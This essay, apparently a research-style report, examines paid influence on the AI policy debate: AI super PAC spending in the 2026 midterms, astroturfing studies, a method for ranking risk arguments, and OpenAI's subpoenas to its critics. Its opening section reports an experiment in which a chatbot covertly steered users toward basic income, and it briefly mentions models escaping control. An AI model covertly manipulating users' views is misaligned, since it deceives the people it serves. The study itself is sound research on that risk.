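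Lack of exposure does not explain everything. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one conversation with the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people the argument reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is a weak argument. The sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

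Build American AI's lifestyle creators also put a line or two about AI into videos on other subjects. If brief mentions work as badly in videos, these probably changed few opinions. However, people may trust a creator they have followed for years more than an assistant they have used for a month, and the experiment did not test that.

Participants noticed the covert persuasion to some extent. They rated the persuading assistant as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An AI company that tried this on its own customers would risk losing some of them. A group that hires influencers faces less risk, because viewers who feel manipulated may blame the influencer rather than the group.

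A determined company might be more persuasive than the researchers were, because they gave their assistant a deliberately cautious instruction and did not train the model to be more persuasive. But a company might also be less persuasive, because the study paid participants to keep talking, and opinions on most political issues are harder to change than opinions on basic income. Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's philanthropy, funded the study and could have welcomed either result. The researchers registered their main comparisons in advance.

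Open persuasion by AI is powerful. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Their advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nothing similar has appeared outside experiments. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, so the lack of known cases is only limited evidence that it isn't happening. But the chatbot experiment suggests that cases are lacking because few people choose to have a long political argument with a machine. Only about half of one per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude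 in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

The chatbot experiment measured whether people changed their view of basic income, not whether they came to think it important. Every group also answered weekly survey questions about basic income, which would have drawn everyone's attention to the subject.

### Fake comments and fake grassroots websites

Other experiments have tested astroturfing. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020) showed 2,353 people online comments that supported Russian positions and appeared to come from ordinary readers. The comments shifted some readers' opinions and made them less certain of their views.

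Zerback and Töpfl found that a few fake comments were enough to bias readers' impressions of public opinion. Of the three forms of inoculation they tested, only one helped, and only for a short time.

A campaign could use this effect on politicians without changing any voter's mind. Suppose 30% of a legislator's constituents oppose an AI bill, but fake comments make the legislator believe that 50% do. The legislator may then vote against the bill even though public opinion has not changed. The broadband industry's fake comments on net neutrality would have had to work this way, since they were meant for officials.

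DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* describes an experiment in which Charles Cho and colleagues built websites about global warming for invented groups, some resembling grassroots campaigns and others corporate front groups. Among more than 200 undergraduates, those who used the front groups' websites became less certain about what causes global warming than those who used the grassroots ones. Students are not typical of the public, but this is the effect tobacco companies wanted when they manufactured doubt.

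In both of these designs, and in the front-group experiments by Pfau and colleagues, researchers showed the message to every participant. A real campaign has to reach people who are busy with other things. In the chatbot experiment, the guaranteed conversation had about ten times the effect of the campaign that had to wait for an opportunity, so laboratory results for fake comments may also greatly overstate their effect in ordinary life. The laboratory studies also did not measure salience.

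### The money behind the midterm campaigns

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested the influence of AI money on a much larger scale, but without random assignment. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, former Facebook policy official Katie Harbath called the spending "a real experiment" in whether such money could sway races.

The main spenders were the rival networks around Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, and Public First Action, which wants them. Both copied parts of their approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake had shown how to collect a huge fund, punish candidates who wanted strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties.

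| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, which gave to the non-profit; Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to a super PAC |
| Known funds | More than $140 million raised, by the network's own account | $40 million from Anthropic; other large donors to the non-profit are mostly unknown |
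| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported the $140 million figure in the spring. By November, Leading the Future had just over $20 million left, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gifts on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026). Yet the group passed $24.3 million to super PACs. If it followed that restriction, the money came from other donors, and the public does not know who most of them are. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* raised the same question about donors when the super PACs had spent only $3.48 million.

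The condition also restricts less than it seems to. Suppose a non-profit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $10 million for education only, it can move all $20 million from the other donors to elections. Election spending doubles to $20 million, even though none of the company's money pays for campaign advertisements. There is no public evidence that Public First Action did this.

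AI super PACs spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate races, according to a tracker run by the researcher Molly White. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts advertising in all House and Senate races at more than $4 billion. The AI spending is equivalent to about 2% of that total, so AI money paid for a small part of what voters saw nationally, though it paid for a large part in a few places.

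### The fight over Alex Bores

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on one candidate, Alex Bores. In October 2025 Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, entered the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

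Leading the Future's side attacked both Bores and the law. In an early advertisement, it warned that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Public First's side spent nearly twice as much in response. Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future can claim that it beat an author of one of the country's main AI safety laws, but the winner, Lasher, does not oppose such laws. The result also shows that outspending the industry does not guarantee victory, although Lasher may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

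Some people think the attack backfired by making Bores and AI better known. Shortly before the vote, Michigan Public judged that the many messages had mainly raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept, quotes Bores as later saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Bores had lost the race, which gave him a reason to describe the campaign that way.

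The attacks may still have made Bores better known, but they were only about a third of the spending. If he did become better known, the $15 million of friendly advertising is at least as likely a cause as the $8.1 million of hostile advertising. News coverage of the fight is another possible cause, and it would have reached people who skipped every advertisement. To separate these effects, researchers would have needed to ask voters an open question about their priorities before the spending began and again during the campaign, in the district and in similar ones. They would also have needed to know which advertisements each voter had seen.

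### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns for Bellingcat, and they often left out AI, whichever network paid for them. The Texas Tribune reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 on one example, an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Gober won the Republican nomination. The advertisement may have helped him, but it could hardly have made voters more or less worried about AI risks.

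Many of the advertisements did not mention AI, which suggests that the sponsors did not expect the subject to win votes. They may have been right, or they may have found, like other lobbies, that voters respond more to party loyalty. Either way, most of this spending is a poor test of whether money can change which AI risks people think about.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out which audiences saw which messages. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future's network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which paid for media placement, production and consulting. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that this hid the firms that did the work. The commission had too few members to act on the complaint. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. Without the firms'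 names, researchers cannot easily match the money to messages and audiences.

### What happened in November

Both networks became much more cautious after the primaries and had spent only $8.5 million on the general election by late October. Sledge calculated that contested general-election races had received just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending, which is money spent for or against particular candidates. The final share was probably a little higher, since Leading the Future's network eventually spent $4.8 million on one of these races, for a Senate seat in South Carolina.

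The Republican it supported in that race, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats win control of Congress.

A swing towards the Democrats explains the defeats of Republicans supported by the AI networks more simply than a backlash against AI money does. In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article, argues that the money drove voters away. Stan cites a tally by Fortune of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. But Republicans also lost in many places where AI companies had spent nothing, and if voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation, the Republicans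 whom Public First supported should have done better.

A poll for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules, supports the backfire theory more directly. About three quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. But the sponsor wanted that answer, and people are poor judges of how they would vote. The result also applies only to voters who know about the help, and someone who saw the Gober advertisement would have had no reason to think of AI.

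Win rates are just as hard to interpret, because a super PAC can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examines a claim by the spokesman for Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC, that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

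A group's claim of credit for a single victory is also unreliable. After Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, Fairshake said the defeat was "thanks to our efforts". In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, and Brown won. The money may have made a difference in both elections, in only one of them, or in neither.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto supplied most of the $250 million, so the losses are little evidence about AI spending alone, but they suggest that the model the AI networks copied was less reliable than it had looked. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, similarly concluded that this way of turning money into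 power was less dependable than it had seemed.

### What sponsors promoted and what people worried about

The worries that people reported in 2026 poorly matched the ones sponsors were paying to promote, especially the ones the industry promoted. This suggests that sponsored messages did not set the public's priorities.

| Message | Who paid to promote it | What people told pollsters or did |
|---|---|---|
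| America must not fall behind China | Build American AI | The parties were much further apart on foreign competition than on protecting workers or keeping AI under human control |
| America should build more data centres | Build American AI | About 70% opposed one in their area, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures |
| State AI rules would crush innovation | Leading the Future's network | Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control |
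| AI could escape control or cause extinction | ControlAI and other safety groups | 73% were concerned about human survival when a pollster asked, but extinction came last among people's worries in the Seismic Foundation's research |

Campaign Legal Center notes that people who opposed local data centres mainly cited the environment and quality of life. Despite Build American AI's messages about jobs, many people also worried about job loss, and eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers.

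Agenda-setting has less effect on issues people can see for themselves, such as data centres, so the industry had a better chance of drawing attention to China. The polls do not show whether it succeeded, because pollsters named the risks in their questions and did not compare people who had seen the messages with people who had not.

The safety groups have no clear evidence of success either, since news about rogue AI agents could also explain the concern about human survival. A poll of the public also would not show whether the groups had influenced experts and officials.

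The industry's campaigns may have had an effect despite the poor match, because opposition to data centres might have been even stronger without them. Build American AI began its data centre campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, so researchers might be able to test this by comparing opinion there and in similar states before and after the advertisements started. They would need to allow for the group's reasons for choosing those three. If opposition rose by six points in the three states and ten in the others, for example, the campaign may have slowed the rise.

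### Fear of being targeted

Politicians may respond to a super PAC even when voters do not. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the spending on Bores was really about "sending a message to other candidates". Whichever side won could use its victory to threaten other candidates.

Such a threat can work with little spending. Suppose a legislator has a 90% chance of re-election. She thinks that sponsoring a strict AI bill would bring a 20% risk of a hostile $5 million campaign, which would cut her chance to 75%. Sponsoring the bill would then lower her overall chance by three percentage points (0.2 × 15). If she decides that this is too much and drops the bill, the super PAC has no reason to spend against her, and election filings would not show that the threat had worked.

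Politicians appear to have felt this pressure. Axios reported in the spring that candidates in both parties were "feeling the heat" from well-funded AI groups. It also reported that Innovation Council Action, the group linked to David Sacks, planned to score legislators on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose. Legislators who knew of the plan could feel pressured by it without seeing an advertisement.

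Axios described candidates as also feeling pressure from voters, who pushed the other way. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that general-election candidates were trying to appear more favourable to AI safety and regulation than their opponents, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of the industry. But a candidate could praise regulation in a speech and then avoid sponsoring a strict bill, so public statements are weaker evidence than what legislators do in office.

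Congress had not passed a major AI safety law by the midterms, the outcome that opponents of strict rules would want. But NPR pointed out in June that Congress was stalled on nearly everything. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, said the main disagreement was over whether to spend much time on federal AI legislation. Super PACs may have contributed to the delay, but a divided Congress in an election year could have produced it without them.

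The November elections probably weakened the threat. White argues that crypto super PACs get much of their influence from legislators' fear of them, and that their losses have reduced it. The same reasoning applies to AI money. If the legislator in the example now thinks a hostile campaign would lower her chance of re-election by only five points, sponsoring the bill lowers her overall chance by one point instead of three. Even Altman, whose company's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

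Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates who were likely to win. The money cannot have changed many of those results, but it may still buy the industry gratitude or access. Sledge suggested that the aim could be to gain "a few friends in Congress", since a small number of members can sometimes stop a bill.

The new Congress meets in January 2027, so its members have not yet voted on AI. Once they do, researchers can compare members who received the industry's help with members of the same party who had similar records but received none. The comparison should begin with what members said about AI before the industry spent the money, because super PACs choose candidates who already agree with them. A member who opposed AI rules in 2024 and opposes them again in 2027 was not necessarily influenced by the spending. A member who sponsored strict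 rules but dropped them after receiving help or seeing a colleague attacked would be much better evidence of influence.

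## How to rank risk arguments when some have been promoted

Even if paid campaigns change few minds, anyone who knows about them has to decide how to judge the arguments they promoted. It is a mistake to assume that a risk is important because everyone is talking about it. People who have just realized this are especially likely to make another mistake, which is to dismiss a risk because somebody profits from the warning.

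The prominence of a risk is a poor guide to its danger. Texans, for example, grew more afraid of crime while the crime rate was falling. But a risk that is already hurting many people will usually produce complaints, so a prominent argument is worth examining before deciding how much weight to give it.

### When a source's interest matters

Philosophers call the second mistake the genetic fallacy, which means accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it. David Sacks came close to it in 2025, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on donors who fund work on catastrophic risk. Roytburg reports that Sacks pointed to polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. Even if the donors' money explained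 it, we would know only how Americans came to distrust AI, and they might still be right. Wealthy people's belief in a serious risk is no reason to accept it, but it also "isn't an argument against it", as Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of effective altruism, said in reply.

A source's interest matters when we have to take the source's word. Suppose an engineer who works for a data centre's owner tells a council that the local aquifer refills every winter. If the council has ten years of readings from the wells, it can check the claim without considering who pays the engineer. Without them, it has only the engineer's word, and the salary matters because someone in that job might say the same about an aquifer that was running dry.

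Many cases fall in between. If the engineer hands over only some of the readings, the council can check those but has to take the engineer's word that there are no others.

Most people can check very little for themselves. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) cite research suggesting that non-experts often have to decide whom to trust before they can decide what is true. They asked 439 students to rate scientific claims about unfamiliar or invented subjects, such as a chemical in a foot powder that supposedly lowered the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism, such as that the foot powder study had no control group or that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for eight years.

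On a six-point scale, a flaw in the research lowered agreement by an average of 0.63 points and a conflict of interest lowered it by 0.59. The difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance. A degree from a university with low standards had almost no effect.

The students could not inspect the studies, so it was reasonable for them to care who was paying the scientist. But a missing control group deserves more weight than a scientist's funding. Without a control group, the foot powder study provides almost no evidence about cancer, whereas a consultant's study might be sound. Someone who wants to discredit a good study can therefore do about as much damage by pointing to its funding as by finding a real flaw, and with much less work.

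### Counting ten endorsements

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. Ten pharmacists then say that it does. Each of them would be 1.5 times as likely to say so if the claim were true as if it were false, and each reached that view independently. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by 1.5 for each pharmacist:

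(1/9) × 1.5^10 ≈ 6.4, and 6.4 / (1 + 6.4) ≈ 0.865

Ten endorsements, each weak evidence on its own, have together raised the probability from 10% to about 86.5%. The reader then learns that an agency working for a rival chatbot company recruited all ten endorsers and gave them the same brief. How strong the endorsements are as evidence now depends on why the campaign exists.

| Where the ten endorsements came from | Multiply the odds by | Probability that the claim is true |
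|---|---|---|
| Ten pharmacists who judged independently | 1.5^10 ≈ 57.7 | 86.5% |
| Three separate groups, whose members copied one another | 1.5^3 ≈ 3.4 | 27% |
| One campaign, 1.5 times as likely to run if the claim is true | 1.5 | 14% |
| One campaign that would have run either way | 1 | 10% |

In the last case, the reader should go back to 10% and go lower only for a specific reason, such as believing that a company with good evidence would have published it instead of hiring an agency.

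Some of the pharmacists may have held their views before the agency called. In that case the reader needs to know how many pharmacists it approached in total. If it asked ten and all ten agreed, their agreement is strong evidence. If it asked 2,000 and hired the only ten who agreed, the reader has learned very little, even though all ten are sincere.

Many endorsements of an argument can also come from one source without any campaign. The researcher Shaolei Ren worked on both of the best-known estimates of how much water chatbots use, and the thousands of people who repeated those estimates added nothing to the evidence.

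### A procedure for ranking risks

Journalists have limited space, officials have limited staff and funders have limited budgets, so they all have to rank risks. They can reduce the influence of promotion on their rankings by doing the steps in a particular order.

Anyone ranking these arguments should start by writing down the strongest version of each, in words its best advocates would accept. This protects against judging a position by its weakest arguments, including those an opponent has chosen to publicise. If the only available version comes from a critic, they should ask an advocate for a better one.

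Next they should trace the evidence for each argument to its independent origins. Fifty articles may depend on one study, and five campaign groups on one donor. The number of independent origins affects how likely the claim is to be true, but not how bad the harm would be.

People ranking the arguments should score each risk on three things before looking at polls or media coverage. Severity is how many people would suffer and how badly, including whether they could recover. Likelihood is the chance of the harm within a stated period. Tractability is how much of the harm a realistic measure would prevent. At least two people should score the risks independently and write down their reasons.

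For example, an official compares a harm that is certain to affect 10,000 people with one that has a 1% chance of affecting five million people just as badly. A new rule would prevent half of the first harm, while another rule, at the same cost, would prevent a tenth of the second. The expected benefits are equal:

10,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 5,000 people

5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5,000 people

The second rule's benefit falls to 500 people if the chance of the larger harm is 0.1%, and rises to 50,000 if it is 10%. The ranking depends entirely on that estimate, which can't be inferred from how much coverage an argument gets.

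Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that estimates of AI catastrophe can't be calibrated because there are no past cases, and that objection applies here. Scorers should therefore use a range of estimates and check whether the ranking changes within it. If the ranking stays the same, they can act without settling the dispute. If it changes, money may be best spent on research or incident reporting that would narrow the range.

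They should compare their ranking with the coverage only after scoring the risks. A risk they scored low but many people worry about deserves a second look, because the public may know something the scorers missed. Elected officials also have a duty to respond to what voters care about, even when they would rank it differently. They can do this openly by recording public concern as a separate consideration, so that it doesn't inflate their estimate of the danger.

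Anyone who follows the AI debate will have heard the campaigns before scoring these risks, so the order of work gives only partial protection. Effective altruists use similar criteria to choose causes, and people who distrust that movement may distrust the method too. By the standard above, they should look for a fault in the criteria themselves. One weakness is that a very large guess about severity can outweigh everything else, which tends to favour the risks that effective altruists already worry about.

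### Harms that nobody is paid to promote

The last step is to look for risks missing from the list. Sponsors promote some arguments and attack others, but a harm may also go unmentioned because no organisation would gain by talking about it.

The loss of human skills may be an example. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI developers and technical researchers have overlooked chatbot addiction and deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people stop using because they hand the work to AI. Neither harm is among the seven risk arguments that take up most of the public debate, although addiction overlaps with harm to children.

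They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for keywords. Among about 18,000 papers in 2025, they found only ten on threats to thinking or mental health and none on deskilling. They also searched technical documents on seven families of models, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, and found that companies paid far more attention to hate speech, violent content, misuse and factual errors than to these threats.

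Ten papers in 18,000 makes the neglect look worse than it is, because most AI papers have nothing to do with safety. Among the roughly 2,000 that do, the share is about 0.5%. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words, and psychologists and doctors usually publish elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard review about a dozen studies of these harms and say that the press covers them. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the people who build and test AI models have given these harms little attention.

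Some of the studies Chalkidis and Søgaard review are worrying. In a trial with nearly 1,000 management consultants, those who had AI did better at unfamiliar data science tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills involved. Doctors got worse at performing colonoscopies after regular exposure to an AI assistant. The evidence on addiction is weaker. A four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users found that heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but lonely people may also use chatbots more. Addiction to AI is not a formal diagnosis, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most of the research relies on surveys that cannot separate cause from effect.

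They suggest five reasons for the neglect, while saying that the list rests largely on their own perception:

- Companies work first on harms that the law already covers.
- They also prefer problems whose solution makes customers trust the product.
- A violent answer is easy to spot, whereas a fading skill may take months to notice.
- Researchers need publications and choose problems on which they can make quick progress.
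- Universities tend to follow the industry's agenda.

None of these requires anyone to hide anything. Commercial interest still matters, because the simplest remedy for overuse is to use the product less, and a company that made its chatbot end long conversations would lose traffic. But OpenAI collaborated on the study of ChatGPT users, so the industry has not completely ignored the subject.

Deskilling does well enough on the procedure's three scores to belong on the list. The harm to each person may be modest, but more than a billion people use AI, and the evidence that some skills fade is reasonably good. Tractability is harder to judge. Chalkidis and Søgaard told a chatbot to ask users questions before giving long answers, and it did so in three simple examples, but they did not test whether users kept their skills. Time limits would be a more direct remedy for addiction, and California's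 new law already imposes them for minors, so adults are the more neglected group.

Many harms have no sponsor because they are trivial, so the absence of a sponsor is not evidence that a harm is serious. Someone looking for neglected risks should talk to people who see harm in their work but have no lobby to report it, such as teachers who mark essays or nurses who check an AI system's advice. The harms they describe should then be scored in the same way as any others.

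### Water use and loss of control

The arguments about water and loss of control are so different that comparing them is a useful test of the procedure.

| | Water use | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest version | A large data centre could take too much from the supply of a particular dry area | AI systems that act on their own could work against people's wishes, and nobody could stop them |
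| Independent origins | Few for the bottle-of-water figure; many for local shortages, since each area has its own records | Fewer than the number of signatures on open letters, since many signatories know one another's work; incidents in laboratories are separate evidence |
| Severity | Serious for some towns, and usually recoverable | Possibly the death of everyone |
| Likelihood | High in some dry areas, low for the country as a whole | Disputed; informed estimates range from negligible to more than 10% |
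| Tractability | High; officials can demand figures, limit use during droughts or require other cooling methods | Uncertain for the most capable systems; testing and incident reports are feasible now |

A county official in a dry area should probably rank water first, because the harm is likely and the official can prevent it. The official can do almost nothing about loss of control of AI. A national legislature can do more about that risk, and even a small chance of it justifies some effort because the harm could be so large and permanent. The legislature has little reason to treat water as a national emergency.

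The table also shows what evidence would change the ranking. A drop in water levels in a town's wells should change it, but another celebrity's post about a bottle of water should not. Another executive's signature on a warning about extinction should change it very little, whether or not the executive is sincere. A detailed account of what happened when a model escaped its restrictions would be more useful, as would a test in which capable models repeatedly had the chance to resist control and did not.

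### The cost of suspicion

Readers who have learned about front groups may start to suspect them everywhere. An accusation of hidden funding is easy to make, and the accused group has to prove that the funding does not exist. If companies accuse innocent groups as often as guilty ones, an accusation alone is not evidence of guilt.

In 2026 several wealthy investors and officials said that China was paying Americans to oppose data centres. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who had invested in a huge data centre in Utah, had accused two local organisations of being Chinese "cells", which both denied. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, said O'Leary had claimed that it received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Its tax documents recorded about $200,000 in revenue for 2024, similar to earlier years.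 Those documents cannot rule out later payments, but the accuser should provide the evidence, and O'Leary did not answer NPR's requests for comment.

Even so, the chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked the FBI and two presidential advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence in the debate.

Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, found the evidence for Chinese influence on opposition to data centres weak, even though he has spent much effort rebutting claims about AI's water use. Registered voters went from an even split on a nearby data centre in August 2025 to 71% opposed the following May, and the known Chinese operations were too small and ineffective to explain that shift. Masley accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some fringe groups in the United States, and that these groups have helped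 to block data centres in one or two places. The suspicion of Chinese influence therefore has some basis, but it does not apply to most opponents, and who repeats a resident's complaint about a water bill has no bearing on whether the complaint is valid.

Organisations that accept a company's money do not always adopt its views. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that PICO California, a member of a coalition critical of OpenAI, accepted a $450,000 grant from the company's foundation and planned to stay in the coalition. Anyone who inferred its position from the grant alone would have been wrong.

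### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to ask its critics who was funding them. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure. In that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, which had supported a California transparency bill for large AI companies (SB 53), and the Midas Project, which later investigated Urban Legend and Acutus.

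Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had quickly filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding. The company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the critics kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them".

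It was fair to ask whether Musk had secretly paid for Encode's work, because if he had, the court and the public would have had good reason to discount its claim to be independent. But OpenAI's demands went well beyond Musk. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is scathing about the company, reprints the nine requests that Kwon published.

| What OpenAI asked Encode for | Does the stated reason explain it? |
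|---|---|
| Records of any part Musk played in founding or funding Encode | Yes |
| Contacts with Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI | Largely; Musk had reportedly sought the help of Meta's chief executive in a bid for OpenAI, and had given money to the institute in 2015 |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Partly; another competitor could be among them, but so could many unrelated donors |
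| All documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it | Only if they reveal coordination with Musk or a competitor |
| All documents about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | No, apart from any that concern Musk |

Kwon replied that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said the group had objected to the demand for private communications and that OpenAI never answered. By October the time for gathering evidence had passed, and Kwon said most of the company's questions remained unanswered.

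Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Nothing OpenAI published contradicted him. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he would gladly have told the company that Musk did not fund his group either. OpenAI instead asked for all of the group's funding sources, including when each donor gave and how much. Johnston called the breadth of the demands "egregious" in The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

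Calvin believes OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. The request about SB 53 supports that view, especially since it arrived while legislators were still debating the bill. But the motive is inferred from the scope and timing of the requests, and a company facing a hostile Elon Musk might also have let its lawyers ask for too much. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who thought Musk was "out to get us" but still objected in public to the company's tactics, writing that "this doesn't seem great."

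The subpoenas could do harm whatever the motive. Encode had three full-time employees. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that advocates feared the hint of a link to Musk would damage their credibility, and the experiment by Barnes and colleagues suggests they were right to worry. Robert Ross, whom OpenAI had appointed to a commission on its charitable work, called the subpoenas "distressing".

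### What disclosure can and cannot do

If sponsors had to identify themselves, readers would not need to guess who they were, and companies would have less excuse for broad demands. If ten creators praised American AI and all named the same sponsor, a viewer could also count the ten videos as one campaign, without concluding that any of the creators was lying.

The simplest rule for influencers would require a label on each paid post naming who paid for it. Everyone who sees the post would see the label, whereas an investigation published months later reaches only a few of them. WIRED (2026) points out that influencers are not bound by journalists' ethical standards and that many do not always say who pays them. Under US consumer-protection rules, creators are supposed to disclose payment for promoting a product, but election rules do not clearly require the same for political posts. A labeling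 rule would have to cover creators paid by the safety movement as well as those paid by the industry.

A label is of limited use if it names a group that hides its donors. Campaign Legal Center says that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to affiliated super PACs and dark-money groups before the 2026 midterms, and it wants stronger rules to help the public trace such money. Arizona voters approved one such rule in 2022. It requires groups that spend more than $50,000 on advertising in a statewide election to name the original source of contributions above $5,000, even if the money passed through other organisations. Donors can first opt out of having their money spent this way. But a rule about election advertising would not cover a video about China that mentions no candidate.

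The main objection to donor disclosure is that it can expose people to retaliation and discourage them from supporting unpopular causes. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights group NAACP to hand over its membership lists, because members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced violence. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. It has been more willing to accept disclosure of election spending, reasoning that voters need to know who is trying to influence them.

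thezvi used the 2021 ruling to argue against some of OpenAI's requests to Encode. People who want to know who funds Build American AI should notice that Encode's donors can make the same claim to privacy. A consistent rule would apply to both groups, start at a high enough sum to leave out ordinary supporters, and come from a legislature in advance, so that a company could not impose it on a critic in the middle of a dispute.

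Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than those who heard no disclosure.

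Other people discount industry-funded research too much. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in who had paid for them. The doctors trusted trials less when a drug company had funded them, even if the methods were rigorous. A funding statement can therefore lead readers to reject good research, much as the students in the foot powder experiment marked down a scientist for being a consultant.

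The same problem arose with NBC's story about the subpoenas. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI privately complained about who had paid the reporter, who was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell's funders include the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC then added a disclosure, which it should have included from the start, because a funder can influence which stories get written even if, as Tarbell says, it never directs coverage. But readers could examine the text of the subpoenas, so the fellowship was no reason to doubt the story's central facts.

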